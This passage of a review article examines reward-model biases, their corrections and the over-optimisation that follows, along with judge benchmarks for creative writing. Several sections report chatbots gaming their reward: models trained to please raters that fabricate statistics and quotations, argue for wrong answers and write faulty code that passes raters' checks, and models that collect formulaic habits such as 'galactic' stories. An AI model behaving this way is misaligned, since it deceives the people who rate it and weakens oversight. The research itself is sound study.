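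The developer should subtract just the undeserved part of the trend, but the scores show only the total. A trend of 1 could be half deserved, as here, or entirely bias. Better curve fitting won't separate the two, because that requires knowing how length relates to quality.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this problem occurs in practice. They write that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they neglected the legitimate influence of length. They say their own method, which adapts the correction, reduces unnecessary verbosity while improving the answers. The gains on RewardBench are compatible with their criticism, since a correction's effect depends on how length and quality are related in the test answers.

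### Rewriting answers to change one feature

A developer can find the undeserved part by comparing answers that differ only in length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate only that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting would not distort the comparison. Three people judged each pair.

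The researchers then measured skew and miscalibration in four reward models. Skew is how often the reward model gives the exaggerated version the higher score. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. An ideal reward model would have the same skew as people and no miscalibration.

When padding was the only difference between two answers, the reward models on average scored the padded one higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. This supports the fixable view, because human judgment contained the information needed to correct the bias and the reward models had failed to learn it. However, the participants had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary raters.

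With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. If this preference is a bias, people share it, so comparing the models with human majorities cannot detect it.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding. They added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the label, which taught the reward model to still prefer the original winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, roughly as many as Zhang and colleagues had needed to plant a bias. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, also uses generated pairs to separate content from verbosity.

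Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the results by feature, in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration | Agreement among human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
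| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 | 74.1% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 | 80.7% |

Only the decreases for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers made the human judgments on vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

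Miscalibration may have risen slightly for sycophancy and structure because the reward models' skew was already at or below the human level, as the researchers note. The new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, so training overcorrected again by pushing the reward models further against it.

For length, the reward models' skew moved towards the human figure, but their agreement with the majority on individual pairs barely improved. This may be partly because the human majority was close to random on many pairs, and no reward model can match a random majority. The measure of agreement among the judges counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people voting at random would average 75%. The judges scored 71.9% on length. They leaned towards the shorter answer overall but disagreed about which pairs were exceptions.

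### Reward models that now penalise length

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias by selecting their training data carefully. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this had worked. Four were recent models at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

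They used grade-school maths problems, where a solution can get longer without changing the answer. For each problem they collected a concise correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a rewrite of the correct one padded to about 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column of the table shows the result after a repair explained below.

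| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct and verbose | Correct and verbose, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa showed the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It could not distinguish concise correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it usually scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one when the correct solution was padded. The four recent models were biased against length, and padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points. A reader may reasonably dislike a solution nearly three times as long as necessary, but would be unlikely to prefer an incorrect one.

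The same four models still gave longer answers higher scores on average across RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who looked only at those correlations would conclude that the models favoured length, and correcting for that would worsen the penalty on long maths solutions.

Confidence also had a large effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions from four benchmarks. The rate at which reward models scored the correct answer above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the models usually gave the confident one the higher score. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

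### Projecting a feature out of the reward model

The repair in the last column of the table works inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Fein and colleagues average these points for verbose correct solutions, do the same for concise ones, and take the direction from one average to the other. If h is the point for a new answer and p is that direction, scaled to length 1, the repair replaces h with

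h − α(p · h)p

The term p · h measures how far the answer lies along the verbose direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1, the final layer scores all answers as if they had the same position along that direction. This method, called projection, requires no retraining.

It recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of the four recent models and made little difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. It also removed DeBERTa's preference for long solutions, and accuracy on those solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. DeBERTa's earlier accuracy on them had come entirely from that preference. Without it, the model did no better than chance, because removing the bias had not improved its maths.

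Projection also almost eliminated the penalty for hedging. Adding a hedge had previously lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model, but the change was now within four points of zero. The repaired models still usually scored the plain version of an answer higher when they had ranked the answers correctly without hedges, but mostly scored the hedged version higher when they had ranked them wrongly. The reward models therefore contained some useful information about their own reliability, which the general penalty for hedging had hidden.

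In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the level a reward model favoured correlated with correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the AllenAI model, full projection also removed the justified part of the model's response to stated confidence, cutting the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10. Half-strength projection instead raised it to 0.33.

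Results were mixed for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. On multiple-choice maths, projection reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6.

Projection did not cleanly remove sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models endorsed the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. With Skywork-Qwen-8B on one benchmark, projection reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16%. But it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model got wrong on its own, from 57% to 16.8%. Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and projection reduced agreement in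 both cases.

The researchers also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as a bias that is hard to remove by projection. They calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others. All five reward models tended to score answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B higher, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Most of the other correlations were weaker.

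The evidence that projection fails for style is weaker than the evidence that it fails for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues argue that a single direction cannot capture style, but they do not report trying to project it out of the rewards. They trained a simple classifier to detect style from the reward models' internal representations, removed one direction from those representations, and trained a second classifier. For four of the five models, the second classifier did little better than guessing, much as with length. Projection might therefore work better on style than they expect.

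### What happens when a chatbot trains on the corrected score

A correction to a reward model is useful only if the model can still recognise good answers. Fein and colleagues found that removing length bias lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while removing the hedging penalty left it unchanged. They report that no repair made the reward models significantly worse, but they treated any loss under five points as acceptable. Five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a loss that matters to developers could pass their test.

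They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems. Projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points. None of the recent models changed by more than 0.2 points.

Subtracting Huang and colleagues' curve lowered average accuracy to 61.2% in the same test. It also gave three of the recent models a noticeable preference for longer solutions, where they had almost none before. This is probably because the curve pools answers to different questions. If hard problems get long solutions with low scores, the curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it raises the scores of long solutions relative to short ones, even for the same problem.

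The removal test, however, concerns what a chatbot learns from the corrected reward, and most of these experiments only score or select existing answers. Huang and colleagues did train two small chatbots, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using two reward models. For each of about 60,000 requests, a reward model scored five answers from the chatbot. The highest and lowest scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a chatbot to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so.

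With one of the reward models, training on the original scores lengthened Llama's answers from 1,967 to 2,404 characters, while training on the corrected scores shortened them to 1,867. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was 41.8% with the original scores and 51.4% with the corrected ones. An AI judge decides that win rate, so it is only partly independent of the kind of judgment that caused the length bias.

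Huang and colleagues also tested the chatbots on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and following instructions. These are much better independent measures of quality. Training on the original scores lowered the average benchmark result in all four combinations of chatbot and reward model, and the correction recovered between just over a third and about two-thirds of the loss. For Llama with the same reward model, the average was 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training on the original scores and 61.9 with the correction. The fixed penalty did nearly as well as the correction, and slightly better in one combination.

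The fixable view predicts this kind of improvement when a developer removes a bias. But none of the chatbots scored higher on the benchmarks after training than before, so the correction reduced the damage without adding skill. The benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with known answers, so they cannot show whether the chatbots wrote better letters or stories, where the ceiling view predicts trouble.

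The test was also an easy one, because the original chatbot had written all the training answers in advance. The model in training therefore had little chance to discover new kinds of answer that the corrected reward overrated. Zhang and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they used DPO to train a chatbot on a reward biased towards lists and bold type. Formatting increased far more over three rounds, each using fresh answers from the latest version of the chatbot, than in a single round with the same total number of requests. The first of the three rounds used a third of the requests and produced about as much formatting as the whole single-round run.

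ODIN rated new answers throughout training, but its main comparison was between score and length. This comparison can miss bias substitution, in which the bias shifts from length to another surface feature.

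## Training longer on preference scores: counselling replies and short stories

Training for longer is a harder test of a repaired reward than a benchmark of fixed answers, because the model being trained has time to find new answers that the reward scores too highly.

### How quality rises and then falls

The standard measurements of over-optimisation come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to track the true quality of answers through a whole training run. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and defined its score as an answer's true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those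 labels. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold score of its answers.

At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score went on rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. Two short formulas fit the gold score well. They measure the chatbot's distance from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection the formula is

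gold score = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting model scores 0. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves early on, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 candidates, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

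The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero by d = 7.4. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.4, lets training go 65% further before the gold score starts to fall, to d = 4.5, and raises the peak by 32%, to 1.79.

Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for reward models of every size, and β fell steadily as they got bigger. More labels helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not.

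A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, a method that raises the peak must do more than slow the model's movement away from where it started.

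Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the number of labels limits the gain. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The gain has no upper limit in this formula, but it grows very slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, and the best gain by about 11%. Ten times as many labels also justify only 2.3 more units of KL.

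Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as DPO, which train a chatbot directly on preference labels. It reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The researchers also added a correction for length, which changed the trade-off between win rate and distance, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. This is evidence against length being the main cause, though GPT-4's own length bias may have put the corrected models at a disadvantage.

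Gao and colleagues point out a limitation of all the gold-model experiments. The experiments treat the gold model as right by definition, so they measure only how badly a reward model copies it and cannot show what happens when the gold model is wrong. It is wrong in one of the paper's own examples, a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 chatbot answers, a small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. The reward model's top choice out of 100 was about a tornado and had a negative gold score. Its top choice out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

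### Random errors do less damage

Errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality should not cause a decline, as the best-of-n example showed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to features that correlate with quality in the reward model's training data but not elsewhere. They give length as an example and mention having seen trained models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

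One experiment comes close to testing how random error affects training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on problems in mathematics, science and graph theory. They replaced the correct answers to a randomly chosen share of the problems with wrong ones. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well on separate benchmarks as they did when trained with all the correct answers. Qwen still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Once half the answers were wrong, Llama did worse on mathematics and science, and Qwen did worse on graph problems.

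These errors were only partly random. The wrong entry was always the model's own most frequent mistake on that problem, and it stayed the same each time the problem came up, so repeated attempts could not average it out. But mistakes on different problems probably had little in common, so a model could not raise its score on every problem by adopting one habit, while sound reasoning was rewarded wherever the entry was correct. Llama did badly because it memorised individual answers, and it learned the wrong ones almost as fast as the right ones.

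Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, needed biased pairs in only 0.7% of a preference dataset to give a reward model a strong bias toward lists. The experiments can't be compared exactly, since one trained a reward model and the other trained models to solve problems. Still, a small error in a consistent direction seems more dangerous than a large one in random directions. This fits a proof by Aouad and colleagues that when preference labels are noisy but unbiased, the gain grows with the number of comparisons in the same way as with perfect labels, only with a different constant.

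Rahman and colleagues also tried rewards that needed no answer key, and the errors in these rewards did follow a pattern. One reward favored the answer the model gave most often. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved at science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which guaranteed the reward. Rewarding the model's own confidence led to collapse in every setting. But all these tasks had known answers, so the results apply to letters and stories only by analogy.

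### When raters approve more wrong answers

The gold-model experiments leave out the raters' own errors, which the ceiling view is about. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied these errors on tasks where the correct answer could be looked up. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

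For the questions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model once with a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model learned from people's assessments of arguments like these. For programming, they had too few human assessments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the official set.

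They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 items from each model, before and after training. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a question, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

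| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before | Raters' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On the questions with the specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained models produced false statistics and quotations, along with consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones passed the raters' tests. When Wen and colleagues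 trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training did not give the models a fair chance to be right, which would weaken this as evidence for a ceiling. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, they examined the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

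They re-ran the general-reward version with a newer Llama model, full passages for both models, and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because human raters also work with limited information. But their human raters had the passage, and the published paper does not mention the cuts.

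The re-run supports the view that the bias is fixable. A reward model trained on ordinary votes improved accuracy by 23 points once it was given the evidence, so the original failure on questions came largely from missing information that a developer could easily supply. But the re-run does not show that the raters were reliable, because Chandna and colleagues repeated no human ratings and did not re-run the programming task, where the code cut only about a third of the problem descriptions. People under time pressure did accept many more wrong answers from models trained to please them, and a developer who relied on their ratings would have seen an improvement that had not happened.

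### Penalties that follow the model

The longest study of over-optimisation on tasks that nobody can verify is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). In it, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, on counselling and short stories. In the counselling task, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scores it. In the writing task, the model writes a story from a prompt, and a reward model trained on readers' preferences between stories scores it.

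Each run lasted 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At every step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, 512 in all. One run for each task used the reward model's score alone. The other used a method called Dynalize, which changes the reward as training goes on:

1. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, with their scores, and looks for bad habits among those that scored above their group's average.
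2. It describes a habit as a fault that a judge could recognise in a single answer, such as asking several questions at once. It needs examples from answers to at least two different prompts, and a second check discards anything that an existing penalty already covers.
3. The new penalty joins a list, at most one at a time. A smaller language model checks every answer against the list, and each fault it finds takes 0.5 off the reward.
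4. When a habit no longer turns up, its penalty leaves the list.

The reward model still supplies the main score. The penalties run in parallel with training, so using a large model to look for habits doesn't slow it down.

The researchers measured quality with two benchmarks that were not used in the reward. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients and rates the conversations from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates 96 stories from 0 to 100.

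| Task and reward | Best result | After 200 steps | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score rose throughout, while the benchmark result rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Adding the penalties raised the peak and cut the later fall by more than half, and even the final result was higher than the best result without them. Over the last quarter of training, average reward scores were higher without the penalties (1.00 against 0.92 for counselling and 12.19 against 10.93 for stories), but the extra points had come from making the answers worse.

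### "Okay" and "galactic"

Most of the habits would be harmless in a single answer. But when training used only the reward model, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and a counsellor who begins most replies that way soon sounds like a machine. By the end, more than 90% of replies had at least one of the 20 faults that Dynalize had found, and the average reply had more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. With the penalties, the average reply had fewer than two.

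Many of these faults are forms of length and style bias. Replies repeated the patient's words at length before asking anything, explained the science behind a breathing exercise that nobody had asked about, or offered a list of options. In one example, a patient says their irritation "kinda took over". The model trained on the score alone recaps the week, praises the patient for noticing the triggers, and lists three techniques, partly in bold type. The model trained with penalties asks what that looked like in the moment.

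The stories converged on a theme, and almost all of those from the final model trained on the score alone contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize found 15 faults in the writing task, including stakes that escalate to the fate of the planet, villains who change sides after a short speech, and epilogues that keep repeating the moral. A penalty for excessive length appeared on the list three times in slightly different words.

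The habits also spread to the model's reasoning before its answer, even though the reward model does not score that reasoning. In the writing task, the share of reasoning texts naming the online forum that the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize can only respond to habits that have already appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common just as fast with it as without it until a penalty explicitly covered them. A habit continues to earn points if GLM 5.2 does not detect it or does not classify it as a fault.

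### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the counselling reward model using the list of exploited habits and examples of them. They made about 15,000 new pairs in which the better reply showed none of the listed faults and the worse one showed at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. The new reward model agreed with held-out preferences 78.61% of the time, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When the chatbot was trained on the new model's score, it again improved and then declined.

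The researchers report that the habits in the new run were mostly different ones, which would be bias substitution. But their lists also show that several old habits came back, including stacked questions and long restatements of what the patient had said. The new habits included replies that were too short, such as closing a conversation with only "Night.", which looks like overcorrection.

They conclude that a chatbot will probably find other ways to exploit a corrected reward model, but a single round of retraining is weak evidence for that. The way they chose the pairs may also have undermined the retraining. A reply could count as the better one only if the old reward model had scored it in the top quarter, so the new model also learned to reward whatever undetected habits the old one scored highly. No psychologist judged the new pairs. Gao and colleagues had instead recommended collecting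 fresh human labels during training and updating the reward model repeatedly. By their formula, splitting a run of length d into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, although they did not test this.

Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. In another counselling run, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model was given the earlier ones as input so that it could detect repetition. The benchmark result still fell while the reward model's score rose.

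### What the higher peak is evidence of

Dynalize appears to pass the duration test. The peak, which is the better evidence, rose in both tasks. The runs still ended below their peaks, so the repair was incomplete at 200 steps. Part of that fall may be luck, as with the top-scoring variants on Arena. Part of the rise may be too, because the researchers report only one run for each condition.

The gain was also uneven across the five aspects of a conversation that MindEval rates. About half of the difference between the two final models comes from one aspect, whether the replies sound natural and free of stock phrases. At the end of training, the model with penalties scored 3.66 on it, compared with 3.29 for the other model at its best. On clinical accuracy and competence, the model with penalties scored 3.73 and the other scored 3.66. Removing bad habits clearly made the replies less formulaic,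 but the evidence that it made them better counselling is much weaker.

Each Dynalize penalty removes points that the reward model should not have given, but it also adds a judgement from GLM 5.2, a much larger model than the one in training, about what makes a good reply. Either effect could raise the peak. Baldo and colleagues compare their method only with the reward model alone, and a run in which GLM 5.2 scored the answers directly would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the gain comes from GLM 5.2's judgements, training is now limited by how well GLM 5.2 can recognise a good reply.

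GLM 5.2 was also the judge for both benchmarks, and it played the patients in MindEval. A model penalised for traits that GLM 5.2 marks down should score well when GLM 5.2 is the judge. For counselling, the researchers had two other AI models score the same conversations. Both sets of scores also showed that the penalties helped, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. The counselling result therefore does not depend on one judge's preferences, though it could still depend on preferences that AI judges share. The writing results had no such check, and neither psychologists nor readers assessed the final models. This is a serious gap for fiction, where expert readers and AI judges may favour different qualities.

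Four of the five authors work for Sword Health, a digital health company, and three of those four also helped create MindEval. The company has an interest in showing that a reward model built on psychologists' preferences can support long training. Outsiders cannot repeat the counselling half of the study because that reward model and the patient conversations are private. The writing half uses prompts and a reward model that other researchers have published, so once the promised code is available, anyone could run it for longer than 200 steps and give the stories to human readers.

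## Fiction judged by experts: reward models, chatbots and models trained on novels

No human assessed the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, so the gain they report for fiction rests on one AI judge. Other researchers have collected human judgments of creative writing and checked how often reward models and chatbots agree with them. When the two texts in each pair are alike in length and format, this comparison tests how much signal remains after controlling for those features.

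### Matching pairs of creative writing

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of answers, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, including fantasy stories, eulogies and marketing emails, and an AI model expanded the drafts into full requests. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty chatbots wrote five answers to each request. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

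Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant publishable, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. The raters came from a professional annotation service, had passed a test in criticising creative texts and had eight hours of training. A pair entered the set if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

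Requiring two of three raters to agree excludes very little, because two of them must agree whenever nobody gives a tie. The one-point gap excludes more. The preferred English texts average 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so a typical pair compares a publishable text with a competent or formulaic one. A judge that fails on such pairs is of little use for training a model to write, though doing well on them doesn't show that it can rank two excellent stories.

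The texts are matched too loosely to test what signal remains after controlling for length and formatting. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge who always chose the longer text would probably beat chance. Formatting was not matched, and the raters' instructions give a subheading on every paragraph as an example of formulaic writing. A reward model that scores headings highly would therefore lose points here even if it could also recognise good prose.

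### One model behind the 81.8%

In Ying and colleagues' main result, standard reward models agreed with the raters on 52.7% of pairs, averaged over four models and both languages, while one reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing agreed on 81.8% of the English pairs.

| Reward model | Reasons in text first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
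| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three reasoning models score about 65% when averaged in the same way as the standard models. The best standard model does as well in English as the second-best reasoning model, and its 62.6% is far above the 47% to 53% that random guessing would normally give on 1,200 pairs. AceMath was built to score mathematics, so its performance is weak evidence of what reward models can learn about prose. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's to the first decimal place in seven of eight genres. Such different models are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

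Reasoning alone does not explain RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's 81.8%. Ying and colleagues also asked 14 chatbots to choose the better text. The chatbots averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while the best chatbot, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% without a special reasoning mode. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B must have some other advantage, which the experiment did not isolate. Its results show that a fairly small model can predict trained raters' choices on four English pairs out of five. On fiction, it reached 89.6% in English and 86.4% in Chinese. Some of this accuracy may come from the length of the preferred texts.

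Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, AceMath agreed with the raters 18.2% of the time and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. But nearly all the results for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that it has only 11 pairs and that the two models got 2 and 9 of them right. A model guessing at random would get 2 or fewer, or 9 or more, about 7% of the time, so we should expect a few such results from 21 models and several small genres. Accuracy varies less in the larger genres, so the spread is weak evidence that the models rely on a different rule of thumb for each kind of writing.

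The difference between 52.7% and 81.8% matters a great deal in training. If a judge's scores and the true quality follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the judge puts a random pair in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 52.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 between a judge's scores and quality, and an accuracy of 81.8% corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. Using a perfect judge to pick the best of 16 answers would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations. The judge with 81.8% accuracy would raise it by 1.49, and the judge with 52.7% accuracy by 0.15. Real gains would be smaller, because the pairs in this set are easier to tell apart than random pairs.

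### Newer judges on the same pairs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 263 of the same pairs. Most of the models were newer than those Ying and colleagues had tested. One was run both with and without extended reasoning, making eight results in total. They average 57.7% and range from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and GLM-5.1, the predecessor of the model that judged Baldo and colleagues' stories, scored 59.1%. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but left the average almost unchanged. The test did not include the newest flagship models.

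A judge at 57.7% would gain 0.42 standard deviations by picking the best of 16 candidates. Even if its errors were purely random, it would need more than a billion candidates to match the 81.8% judge's gain from 16.

Part of the weakness is position bias. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that picks the first text both times is right once and wrong once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory answers on 62% of pairs. Its overall score of 58.4% implies that it was right about 72% of the time when it chose the same text in both orders. Developers can easily ask twice and discard contradictory answers, so this judge is more useful than its score suggests. The same correction does little for GPT-5.2, which gave contradictory answers on 46% of pairs and was right on only about 55% of the rest.

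### A reward model trained on stories

If general reward models have learned little about fiction, a developer can train one on stories, as Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) did in *StoryAlign*. To evaluate it, they built a test of 1,133 items, each with a premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. Eight existing reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of them did worse than guessing. The best existing judge was GPT-4o, with 66.3%.

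The researchers then trained two small models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The one based on Qwen3-8B improved from 53.5% to 75.0%, and the one based on Llama-3.1-8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. These figures are not comparable with those from WritingPreferenceBench, because these models chose among four stories rather than two. If the three rejected stories are equally good, a judge who picks the best of four 75% of the time would pick the better of two about 90% of the time.

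The labels are less independent than Ying and colleagues'. Four AI models ranked the AI-written stories, and people checked the rankings. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. The test therefore partly measures agreement with other AI judges, which may help GPT-4o as well as the new models.

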